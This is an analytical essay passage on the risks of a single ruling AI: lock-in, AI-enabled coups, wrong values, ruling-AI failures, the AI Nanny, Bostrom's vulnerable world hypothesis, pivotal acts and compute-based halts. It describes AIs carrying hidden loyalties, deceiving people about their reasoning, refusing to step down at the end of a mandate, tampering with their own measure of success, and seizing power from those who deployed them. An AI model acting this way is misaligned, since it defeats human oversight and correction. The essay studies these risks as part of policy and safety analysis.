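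The third step is harder because the AI has to keep acting on its stored values while it learns about a changing world, and what it learns might gradually change what it wants, as happens to people. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the institution could start an unchanged copy of the original AI for each important decision and tell it only what it needs to know. Several such copies could receive the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. Other AIs could supervise long-running ones and reset them often. If AI systems can suffer, as the paper acknowledges they might, some of this treatment could be seriously wrong. A very cautious institution could also ban any philosophical or technological research that might change its values.

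Finally, the institution has to stop anyone from overthrowing it. One expensive option is to have a loyal AI watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting eight specialised chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the processing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. If the price fell a thousandfold, the cost would drop below 1% of 2022 output. *AGI and Lock-in* cites historical rates at which computation becomes six to 300 times cheaper per decade, so such a fall would take 12 to 39 years at those rates. Less surveillance would probably be enough, since the institution would mainly need to stop people from building powerful weapons, founding a rival or escaping into space.

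The argument that lock-in is feasible doesn't require superintelligence, but it assumes that people can solve at least a simple version of the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could survive that long even if it stopped developing altogether. They are less sure about trillions of years, partly because powerful aliens might intervene. They claim only that lock-in would be feasible, and they accept that almost nobody might want an institution that its own founders could not later change.

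Lock-in could still begin without anyone intending it to be permanent. A government might first secure a few decades of stability, then use that time to extend it to a few centuries. Its leaders might have an urgent reason to start, because fast AI could cause many wars and shifts of power within one human lifetime.

Some permanence could be good. People might want to secure basic rights for ever, or make sure nobody ever uses a weapon that could destroy civilisation. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that resists every change except those from an approved source, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Such an institution is the best reply to the objection from permanence, but it works only if the approved source stays independent of the AI.

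### Tyranny without rivals or successors

The economist Bryan Caplan considered a human version of the same danger in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In extracts on Econlib (2005), he writes that the best thing about totalitarian regimes is that the main ones did not last long. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to move towards a market economy. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

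According to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan argues that past totalitarian regimes ended because foreign military powers defeated them, as in the Second World War, or because new leaders took over and relaxed the system. A totalitarian state has to choose successors who will keep the system going. But while freer countries exist, it must also let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders see abroad may weaken their faith in the regime. Caplan therefore names two great dangers: technologies that help solve the problem of succession, and movement towards world government.

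Earlier tyrannies ended when rivals defeated them or set a better example, or when the tyrant grew old. A single ruling AI would have no rivals and would not age, so neither of these could end its rule if it served a tyrant or held a tyrant's values.

On Econlib (2008), Caplan recalled giving a 5% chance, which he described as a guess, that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He also suggested that people who want to unite the world against threats to humanity should consider whether unification is the greater threat. His 5% also counts futures in which no world government forms, so the risk if one does form must be higher. If the chance of a world government were 25%, his estimate would imply a 20% chance that it became a lasting tyranny.

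The danger may not be so large. 80,000 Hours calls lasting world domination "a tall order" and notes that no totalitarian state has come close to it, though it thinks AI and surveillance may soon make it a real possibility. Succession may also matter less than Caplan believes. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Most dictators must therefore lose power for reasons other than ageing, such as their own supporters turning against them.

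### Who gives the orders

A dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decrees and workers to keep the economy running. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Officials can delay an order or leak it, and workers can strike. Obedient AI could do all of these jobs and would not refuse.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power. Most directly, a head of state or a company's leaders could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. A general who commands robots that obey only him need not worry, as he would with human troops, about whether they will follow an illegal order.

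Someone involved in training an AI might also make it secretly loyal to a particular person or group while it appears to serve the public. If developers then used that AI to help build new ones, it might build the same loyalty into its successors. The armed forces might deploy those successors without knowing whom the AIs would obey in a crisis.

The third way depends on exclusive access. A few people at a leading AI project might have systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. They could run many copies at once and so have the equivalent of a large, highly skilled staff without recruiting anyone who might object.

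A singleton aligned with five people in a company or ministry would let those five rule the world. The better it obeyed them, the less they would need anyone else's consent.

Davidson et al. recommend rules against AI systems helping with coups, checks for hidden loyalties, and wider access to powerful systems. An AI soldier could refuse unlawful orders more reliably than a frightened conscript, and an AI official could apply a constitution without taking bribes. If the makers of a singleton gave it these duties, it might protect people from a coup better than any human institution has.

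But those protections have to be in place before the singleton takes power. Afterwards, outsiders could not force it to accept an inspection, and no other group would have comparable systems to check the results. If people discovered a hidden loyalty in the world's only ruler, they would have no outside ally to ask for help, as a country could if it found one in its army's AI.

A few people who seize power by replacing human soldiers and officials with an AI may not keep that power. They must trust the AI with those jobs, and they have dismissed the people who might have noticed if it stopped obeying. Their attempt could therefore give a misaligned AI its best opportunity to take power from them.

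### The wrong values

Even honest makers of a perfectly obedient AI could give it the wrong values. If the leading powers of 1800 had fixed their values permanently, those values would probably have allowed slavery and denied women the vote. People today can't be sure they aren't making a comparable mistake, especially on new questions such as how to treat digital minds.

A singleton has to settle conflicts between good intentions for everybody. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine one AI that cares only about humans and another that cares about every living thing on Earth. People might live well under either, yet the second AI could regard the first as evil. In another example, one AI respects people's freedom to make their own moral choices, while the other builds a paradise for them whether they want it or not.

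The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in 2004 as a way to avoid choosing the answers in advance. The AI would work out what people would want if they had more time and intelligence, and act on that instead of their current orders. An AI that followed CEV in 1800 might have opposed slavery, because people would have rejected it if they had known more and thought longer.

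CEV still leaves its designers to decide whose wishes count and how the AI should improve people's reasoning. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that children not yet born, animals and computers are all candidates for inclusion. If the AI looked for values that all human cultures share, it might settle on those of early tribes, including pleasure in fighting. If it moved away from those shared values, people's wishes might never converge, or the AI might end up with the values of one group.

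The AI might also get the answer subtly wrong. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that it could make people happier and less aggressive but remove their creativity, or protect every individual while destroying the groups that people value. It could confine everybody for their own safety. Nobody could easily tell whether such a result was an error. If people objected, the AI could reply that they had not yet thought for long enough, and it could give this reply whether or not it was true. CEV might be useful as a source of advice that people were free to reject. But making it the final authority for a singleton would remove the best test of its accuracy, which is whether people accept the result.

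A second proposal is a long period of reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and then spend centuries, if necessary, deciding what to do with the future. The clear advantage over CEV is that actual people would do the thinking and could see where they disagreed. But somebody would have to keep the peace in the meantime, prevent any group from imposing its own answer early and stop propaganda from distorting the debate. An AI with enough power to do all this would already be close to a singleton, and its rules for a fair debate could influence the outcome.

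Such an AI would also have to tell moral progress from corruption. One test in *AGI and Lock-in* is to give a less-informed version of an AI a short, accurate summary of what a better-informed version now wants. If the less-informed version is confident that the other has broken a rule it never wanted broken, the values have probably drifted. But a slaveholder from 1800 who heard an accurate summary of modern law might conclude the same about us. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that its methods can block changes that come from learning and reflection, as well as changes that nearly everyone would want to avoid. Stronger safeguards against drift therefore also make an institution more likely to preserve its founders' mistakes.

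The third proposal is to limit the AI's mandate, either to a few tasks or to a fixed number of years. With a 0.1% yearly chance of irreversible error, the total risk is 4.9% over a 50-year mandate and 63% over a 1,000-year one. If the AI's values turned out to be wrong, people could choose different ones when the mandate ended.

A singleton can by definition prevent any threat to its supremacy, so a time limit works only if the AI itself intends to step down. A properly aligned AI could intend to, but if a misaligned one did not, nobody could enforce the limit. A time limit therefore protects well against mistaken values in an obedient AI but poorly against disobedience. It also only postpones some of the original dangers, because rivals could start to race again once the AI stepped down. And after 50 years, people might have forgotten how to manage without the AI and renew its mandate each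 time it expired.

Of the three, a limited mandate does the most to keep mistakes reversible, and it doesn't require anyone to solve moral philosophy first. It would be more credible if people kept enough independent power to enforce it, but then the AI would no longer be a singleton in the full sense.

### When a ruling AI halts or splits

An AI with good values and honest people in control of it could still suffer technical failures. Turchin and Denkenberger describe such failures at several levels. A stray particle might alter a critical piece of memory, such as the part that describes the AI's goal. The AI might add new faults each time it rewrote its own code, and it might lose control of its surroundings while it restarted. A mistake by its first programmers might have no effect until centuries later. Part of the AI might also start to copy itself like a virus. This happened in Eurisko,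 an early self-improving program, when a self-replicating rule brought the program to a stop.

The longer people had relied on the AI, the worse a halt would be. If it stopped after a year, engineers might still remember how to run the power grid. After two centuries, perhaps nobody would know how, and the AI might control people's food, electricity and medical implants. Some machines might also keep running without supervision. Turchin and Denkenberger mention military drones that could start wars on their own.

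They also consider stranger reasons the AI might halt. It might complete the task its makers gave it and have nothing left to do. It might tamper with its own measure of success and stop acting on the world, much as a drug addict might. Or it might conclude that no goal can be proved from facts alone, decide that its own goals are arbitrary and stop. They think this last failure is especially likely in an AI that can change its goals, as one based on CEV could.

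Turchin and Denkenberger also conclude from Alan Turing's halting problem that nobody, including the AI itself, can predict whether it will halt. This conclusion is too strong, because Turing showed only that no single method can give the right answer for every possible program. Engineers can still prove that some particular programs will keep running. The better reason for concern is that a ruling AI may be too complicated for anyone to prove much about it.

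A split could be more violent than a halt. If the AI builds and tests an improved version of itself, then decides to delete it, and the new version resists, the world may have two rulers. They would have similar abilities and resources, and each could predict much of what the other will do. A ruling AI that had spread into space would face a similar danger from its distant parts, because signals would take too long to reach them for the centre to stay in control.

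The usual engineering reply is to add backups. Copies in many places could keep working if one failed, and a "safe mode" could maintain essential services during repairs. These measures help a great deal with independent hardware faults but much less with a design fault, because every copy shares it. Error correction doesn't remove design faults either, because it only ensures that a computer runs its program as written, including any mistakes.

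Different designs would be less likely to fail together, and Turchin and Denkenberger suggest a less centralised AI built somewhat like the internet. But they warn that its parts would be more likely to go to war with each other. People could also keep their own power stations, food supplies and technical skills in reserve. This would cost money, but it would make a breakdown of the singleton less dangerous. It would also leave people with some means of resisting the AI, which would make its rule less secure.

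Turchin and Denkenberger consider a late halt unlikely, and they expect the danger from AI to peak before any AI has secured global power. Halting and splitting are therefore weaker objections than abuse or mistaken values, at least for the first few decades. Both become more serious if the AI is meant to rule forever.

### A divided world can get stuck too

A world with many powers may not keep its options open, though opponents of a singleton often assume it does. Competition can reward those who expand fastest, whatever they give up to do it. *AGI and Lock-in* describes one possible future in which intelligent life spreads through space and evolves towards maximum reproduction, even if nobody wants this. If independent groups sent settlers in different directions, they might soon be too far apart ever to agree on common rules. Finnveden and colleagues count that as lock-in too, because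 the world would have become permanently unable to coordinate.

Values could also stop changing in a peaceful world without a ruler. In the past, beliefs have often changed because of new technologies, as when printing helped Protestantism spread, and because new generations replaced old ones. Both sources of change would disappear once people had invented every important technology and stopped dying of old age. And if AI systems were equally effective whatever goals they served, no group would gain an advantage from its values. Whichever values the powerful held at that point might then last indefinitely.

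Supporters of a singleton therefore have a real case, but they need to show that its yearly chance of an irreversible error would be lower than that of the world it replaced, and that somebody could still correct its values once it held power. If the 21.7% risk in the earlier example applied to each century, the divided world's yearly risk would be about 0.24%. The singleton's risk would have to be lower than that, including the risk from every danger it failed to remove. So far, every way to guarantee that its values could be corrected depends either on the AI's goodwill or on leaving other people strong enough to resist it.

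Opponents need to show that a divided world can reduce its yearly risk, because a constant 0.24% would eventually end in disaster too. They do not have to show that it would be safe for ever, because it could still form a singleton later. There is a good reason to wait, since a singleton may never allow a return to a divided world. How long the world can wait depends on how soon a catastrophe, or settlement in space too scattered to govern, would make it impossible to form a singleton.

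## A limited AI guardian, or one decisive act

Much of the fear of a singleton is that it would rule forever and settle moral questions for everyone. An AI could stop a terrorist or a reckless laboratory without doing either. Three proposals aim to provide this protection without a singleton's full control: a guardian AI that serves a fixed term, a large expansion of policing and international government by humans, and a single act that stops every dangerous AI project, with no further intervention.

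### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an AI guardian that would delay the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence starts to grow far beyond human understanding, because nobody knows how to make it go well. Like a human nanny, the AI would watch over people while they grew up and then leave.

The AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans. It would have access to surveillance systems across the world, both online and physical, and it would control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of buildings. Its designers would write its goals down explicitly, and it would choose whichever actions it calculated would serve them best. The goals would tell it to:

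- keep its goals as they are, and avoid raising its own intelligence quickly;
- hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods;
- prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to do its job;
- avoid any action whose result a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance;
- listen to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals.

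Goertzel rests his case on five premises. People cannot halt technological progress even if they want to. Progress lets individuals and small groups do more damage with less skill and money. Humans are becoming less able to notice such dangers and stop them in time. An AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that people could trust to bring about a good Singularity. And a permanent or very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable. The last premise is a value judgement, and it separates the Nanny from a permanent ruler. Goertzel's later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity for ever.

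He himself calls the idea odious, in the way that government is odious, and asks his critics for a less odious alternative that is still moderately realistic.

### Could it stay limited?

Goertzel suggests that the "somewhat more intelligent" AI be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, because it has to spot anyone building a still more intelligent one. He compares its job to that of a friendly, intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. But people would be no better able to check whether the Nanny was following instructions than the chimpanzees would be to check their supervisor.

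According to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a fully friendly superintelligence. Goertzel had already heard a stronger objection, that the Nanny would be harder to build than a friendly AI that rewrites itself, and he found it wholly implausible. An AI that rewrites itself must keep its goals through every change, and nobody can foresee what it will become, whereas the Nanny would stay roughly as it is. He is right that this removes one very hard problem, but the Nanny must still have the goals its designers meant and interpret them sensibly in situations they never imagined, and it would have enough power to make a mistake disastrous.

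His confidence also depends on a particular kind of AI. He thought it would be fairly easy to turn an AI into a nanny if its designers had written explicit goals into it, and harder if they barely understood how it worked, as with a close imitation of the human brain. He expected AIs with explicit goals to arrive first. The leading systems of 2026 are closer to the second kind, since they are neural networks that acquire their behaviour in training, sometimes against their makers' wishes, as with GPT-6.1 Astra.

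Some of the Nanny's goals could also conflict. People are supposed to spend the 200 years working out how to build a successor more intelligent than the Nanny. But a more intelligent AI could threaten the Nanny's ability to do its job, as could any tool for switching it off. The Nanny would have to decide which research to allow. Its duty to respect a strong majority would not resolve the conflict, because the Nanny itself would predict what the majority would oppose.

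Goertzel accepts that the AI might misread its goals, including the goal of considering whether it is misreading them. He recommends becoming familiar with the system before giving it much power. He replied only "Oops" to a critic who suggested that people might see a fatal flaw only after they had started the Nanny, when they could no longer undo their mistake.

As with any fixed mandate, nobody could make the Nanny leave if it stayed past its term. The risk of irreversible error also accumulates over that term, which Goertzel sets at 200 years, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary. At the 0.1% yearly chance in the earlier example, the total over one term is 18%. If nobody has solved the hard problems by then, he suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries, which would raise the total to 33%.

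Somebody would also have to install the Nanny, which Goertzel concedes would require a world government, "sort of". Either one party would impose it without asking permission, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they do today. A party that acted alone would face the same race and threat of war as anyone who tried to create a singleton. It might also build in a secret override. Goertzel thinks fear would discourage this, because outsiders who suspected one might capture the developers and torture them for the password. His other suggestion, an open, international and democratic project, is a much better safeguard, but it brings back the need for cooperation.

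Governments that could cooperate so closely might be able to control dangerous AI without a Nanny. A Nanny could still help if they had agreed on limits but did not trust one another to keep them. That job would be much smaller than the one Goertzel has in mind, and it would not require control of the world's robots.

### A world vulnerable to its own inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom sees a similar need for surveillance, but his argument doesn't start from AI. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed blessings or do moderate harm, and a black ball destroys the civilisation that draws it. People cannot put a ball back. Nobody has drawn a black one yet, which he attributes to luck. If a nuclear bomb had required only glass, metal and a battery, a tiny fraction of humanity could have destroyed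 hundreds of cities, and no government could have confiscated all the ingredients.

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

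The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably prevent even crimes that almost everyone condemns. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely: many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

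He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type 1:** Destruction becomes too easy. If five semi-skilled people need a year to make one small bomb, civilisation would probably survive. If they need a year to make a disease that kills billions, it probably would not.
- **Type 2a:** Powerful actors have strong reasons to cause destruction. Two nuclear powers would be in this position if neither could protect its weapons from a surprise attack, because whoever struck first would survive.
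- **Type 2b:** A great many people each have a reason to do slight damage, and the damage adds up. Climate change would be like this if the emissions that now threaten about 3°C of warming caused 15°C or 20°C instead.
- **Type 0:** A technology carries a hidden danger, and people go ahead with it even though they are cooperating and mean well. Experts can overlook such things. In a nuclear test in 1954, American scientists expected a yield of six megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

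These types correspond fairly well to the ways AI could cause catastrophe. Misuse is a Type 1 danger. The gradual loss of human influence resembles Type 2b, since each firm gains a little by automating its decisions. Bostrom himself gives a race to build superintelligence as an example of Type 2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to a more reckless rival. The failure of a well-meant AI is closest to Type 0.

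### Why policing and world governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe and finds two of them weak. Stopping all technological development would be nearly impossible, and the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Developers could slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but if defence remains much harder than attack, this would only delay the danger.

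Changing people's motives would do little against misuse. Bostrom thinks halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to cause mass death, might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many of them a disaster would require. Suppose there are 1,000 such people, and the number needed is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one to 1,000, so that it is as likely to fall between one and 10 as between 10 and 100 or between 100 and 1,000. Reducing the 1,000 to 500 prevents disaster only if more than 500 people were needed, and the probability of that is about 10%. With a million willing people and the same kind of spread from one to a million, halving their number has a 5% chance of preventing disaster.

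That leaves preventive policing good enough to stop any individual or small group from committing a grave crime, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate despite powerful reasons not to. Some dangers require both. Perfect policing at home does not restrain a government that wants to strike first, and may make that government better at waging war. An agreement to prevent engineered pandemics fails if one state refuses to monitor its citizens, perhaps out of respect for their privacy, and one of those citizens releases a disease that kills billions.

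Bostrom argues that policing and governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities. Type 0 is the clearest exception, because it involves no lawbreaking or failure to cooperate. He adds in a note that leaders with great surveillance powers might even become more prone to the kind of foolish decision that leads to it.

The policing that Bostrom's argument supports also leaves a gap for AI, because it targets acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. Nearly everyone condemns the release of a plague, but training a powerful AI is usually legal and often profitable. Policing could therefore protect against misaligned AI only after governments agreed which systems to forbid, as they would in a treaty that limited AI chips.

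### What it would cost in liberty

Policing this thorough would need something like Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI would interpret the recordings in real time, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. He gave the tag an Orwellian name, the "freedom tag", to remind readers of the full range of ways people might use it.

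A despot with this system could stop a rebellion before it started. An intolerant majority could use it against people with unusual lives or unpopular beliefs, who would lose the protection of anonymity. Even without abuse, people who knew everything was on record might become guarded and conventional. World governance adds the danger that a harmful ideology could capture the only government.

The Panopticon's full surveillance could seem milder than what governments might do without it. Bostrom imagines that, after a few major cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

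A new result in biology might give only hours or days of warning, while a surveillance system would take many years to build. Governments could build one in advance and leave most of it switched off, but this would create what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because anyone who gained control of the system could turn it on. To reduce this danger, designers could require several independent bodies to approve before the system runs, and release only the information an investigation needs. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to such a design but leaves open how likely it is to work in practice. He also points out that starting a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one from being started in a panic.

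Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He offers one reason for stronger surveillance and world governance. He says almost nothing about the reasons against them, because they are already well known, and he gives no overall verdict. He might begin with partial measures, such as closer monitoring of certain biology laboratories. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

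### One decisive act

Some people who fear misaligned AI do not expect governments to act in time. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that the first people to build an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a large task that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world.

His argument starts with how quickly the technology spreads. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train most AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful developers hold back, they only postpone the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide.

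Building a weak, safe AI does not solve this problem. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is very safe, but making one does not stop a careless rival from destroying the world six months later. The careful developers therefore have to stop everyone else from doing so while few others have AGI.

He then argues that no act weak enough to be safe could achieve this. People cannot stop all dangerous AI projects today because those who want to continue are about as capable as those who want to stop them. To stop the projects, people would need an AI that could do things they could not work out for themselves. But an AI powerful enough to overcome the opposition would also be powerful enough to kill everybody. Like a nuclear reactor core, it would be safe only as long as its design kept it under control.

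Recent models have held only short leads, so the two-year estimate now looks too long. This strengthens Yudkowsky's claim that restraint by one developer achieves little.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". He uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be, and he calls it a mild overestimate. Anyone proposing a way to align AI can then ask whether it would work on a system that powerful. He does not advocate burning all GPUs, and he chose an example he could disown because every real pivotal act he knows of lies outside what people consider acceptable in public debate.

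The example would also be incomplete as a plan, because factories could make new chips and someone would have to keep watch and stop them. A pivotal act that needs decades of enforcement becomes something like an AI Nanny.

The argument's weakest claim is that nothing milder would be enough. Yudkowsky supports it partly by observing that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and found none. He also assumes that the other developers will remain unwilling to stop. AI might change their minds, for example by giving them clear evidence of the danger, though he doubts that better public debate would stop every determined project.

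### The harm done by planning it

Andrew Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that a careless project may eventually build dangerous AGI even if the first developer is careful. He rejects the idea that the first developer should therefore shut down the others by force. He expects that a company will probably develop surprising capabilities before it has AGI, and can demonstrate them to neutral, influential outsiders, who can then help regulate everybody.

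He thinks the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and other institutions would become reluctant to work with it. As the company grew, its staff would start to distrust colleagues who questioned the plan. Employees ready to violate other people's boundaries for the greater good might also violate their employer's, and leave with a copy of the AI.

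Rivals would hear about the plan from people who changed jobs, and would fear for their property and perhaps their own safety. That fear would give them a reason to race and take more risks. If the company did get its powerful AI, its leaders would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them or prepare a defence, so they would have little time to find out whether the AI was deceiving them.

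Critch thinks humanity should have some way to shut down AI by disabling hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet, but that AI companies should not plan it. When he wrote, he was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to favour pivotal acts.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-intentioned developers could do harm by misjudging a drastic act, and the more developers are able to act, the more likely it is that at least one will. Suppose that five developers could each carry out an act that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one of them acts. That chance rises to 65% with ten developers and 88% with 20.

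Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It arises when several people share the same goals but judge an action differently, and any one of them can take it alone. The outcome then depends on whoever judges the action most favorably. In Bostrom's example, someone is likely to publish nuclear weapons designs if enough people are able to, however unwise it is.

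If the five developers acted only after a majority vote, at least three would have to make the same mistake for a harmful act to go ahead, and the chance of that is below 1%. Requiring everyone's consent would make a harmful act even less likely, but it could also block a necessary one. If each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a necessary act, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them blocks it.

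Real developers would not err independently, because they read much of the same research and face similar pressures. If they were always right or wrong together, the chance of a wrongful act would be 10% under any of these rules. Voting helps most when voters have different reasons for their opinions.

### A process shared by many institutions

In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch argues that humanity may well need a large change of course, but that many institutions could each make part of it. His example is an "AI immune system", which would combine a much more secure internet with a network of devices that shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but what he calls a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed parts of it.

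Critch admits that such a process would be very difficult to coordinate and might fail. But the world would change piece by piece, and nobody would have to fear one laboratory suddenly changing all of it.

In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounds less frightening only because Critch describes it so vaguely. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether a body with such power would stay friendly to its citizens. Other readers argued that a program complex enough to detect a rogue AI would probably also be complex enough for the AI to hack. They added that it would sometimes raise false alarms, which could have serious consequences if a system in the United States reacted to a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia.

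One commenter on Critch's first essay wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." According to the commenter, people who favour pivotal acts mostly do so because they do not expect to persuade the United Nations or any similar body, and would generally agree with Critch if they thought they could.

Yudkowsky's questions are fair, but they apply at least as strongly to a pivotal act. Whoever carried one out would also have to monitor the world's computers and deal with countries that refused, without having consulted any country first. Critch has the better argument about what AI companies should plan today, because planning a pivotal act would cause distrust and racing at once, while the benefit depends on a powerful and controllable AI that nobody has yet. But he has not shown that a shared process would finish in time.

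### What each proposal would cover

The table assumes that each proposal works roughly as its supporters hope.

| Route | AI Nanny | Policing and world governance | Pivotal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by people | High, through constant surveillance | High | Low, unless it also disables existing AI |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | High against later AIs, none against the Nanny | Partial; states must agree what to ban | High against rivals' AI, none against the AI that performs the act |
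| Races and wars | High once in place; the attempt may start a war | High, if governance includes the great powers | Partial; ends the AI race but may start a war |
| Seizure of power | Worse if its makers keep an override | Worse if a small group captures the system | Worse; one group gains dominance |
| Gradual loss of influence | Low; people give up control for 200 years | Partial, if governments act on a slow danger | Low; a delay at most |
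| Failure of a well-meant AI in charge | None; creates this danger | Partial; governments could refuse to install a ruling AI | None while the AI is in use |

None of the three reliably protects against a seizure of power. Policing and world governance leave the most room for correction, because human officials run them and other people can replace those officials, at least at first.

In an example with invented figures, each of the six routes to catastrophe carries a 4% risk, for a total of 21.7%. If policing and governance removed 90% of the risk from misuse and war and half of the risk from takeover and gradual loss of influence, the total would fall to 12.2%. The measure would be worth taking as long as its own chance of causing a catastrophe, including a lasting tyranny, stayed below about 10.9%.

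If the risk of takeover is 4%, a pivotal act that removed 90% of that risk and nothing else would do more harm than good if its own chance of causing a catastrophe exceeded 3.6%. The limit rises to 13.7% if the takeover risk is 15%, and to about 94% if it is 95%. Yudkowsky thinks AGI is almost certain to kill everyone on the present course, and writes that he would therefore accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

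## An enforced international halt on advanced AI

An AI Nanny and a pivotal act both depend on someone building a powerful AI. Governments could instead agree to stop building such systems and make everyone else stop too. They could do this without first solving alignment, but they would need to know what other governments, companies and laboratories were doing with their computers.

### From a slower pace to a stop on all computing

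People who call for a halt can mean very different things.

| Type of halt | What it would stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Slower pace | New models from arriving, or entering use, as fast as they otherwise would | All AI development, with delays |
| Cap on training | Any new model that takes more than a set amount of compute to train | Existing models and smaller new ones |
| Ban on superintelligence | Systems that meet a legal definition, and perhaps the steps that lead to them | Other AI |
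| Stop on advanced chips | Growth in computing power; if existing chips also shut down, most training and use of large models | Ordinary computing on older chips |
| Stop on all computing | All AI | Only what people can do without computers |

A slower pace reduces the danger only if people use the extra time well. Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI campaigns for a ban, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. He is right if developers end up with the same system and the same safety methods a few months later. But safety researchers and lawmakers could make progress in those months.

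In practice, a ban on superintelligence needs a cap on training compute or something like it, because officials can enforce a cap earlier. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take, so an inspector can refuse permission in advance. Whether a ban applies depends on what a system can do, which nobody can reliably predict before the system exists. A British bill of September 2026 defines superintelligence by its capacity to damage national security by overpowering or evading human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). By the time anyone could demonstrate that capacity, it might be too late to enforce the ban. The bill would therefore also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could go into such a system.

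### Why compute is the usual point of control

Training a leading model takes researchers, data, algorithms and compute. Researchers can move abroad, and anyone can copy an algorithm in seconds. Compute comes from physical machines, which are expensive, bulky and hard to make.

Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A government with influence over one step in the supply chain can affect who gets chips everywhere. On 16 November 2026, for example, the United States announced that shipments of advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through data centres in other countries,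 according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use a lot of land and power. Specialists often measure their size in H100s, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

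Inspectors can count chips and operations. They would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can measure that before training, so compute serves as a rough substitute.

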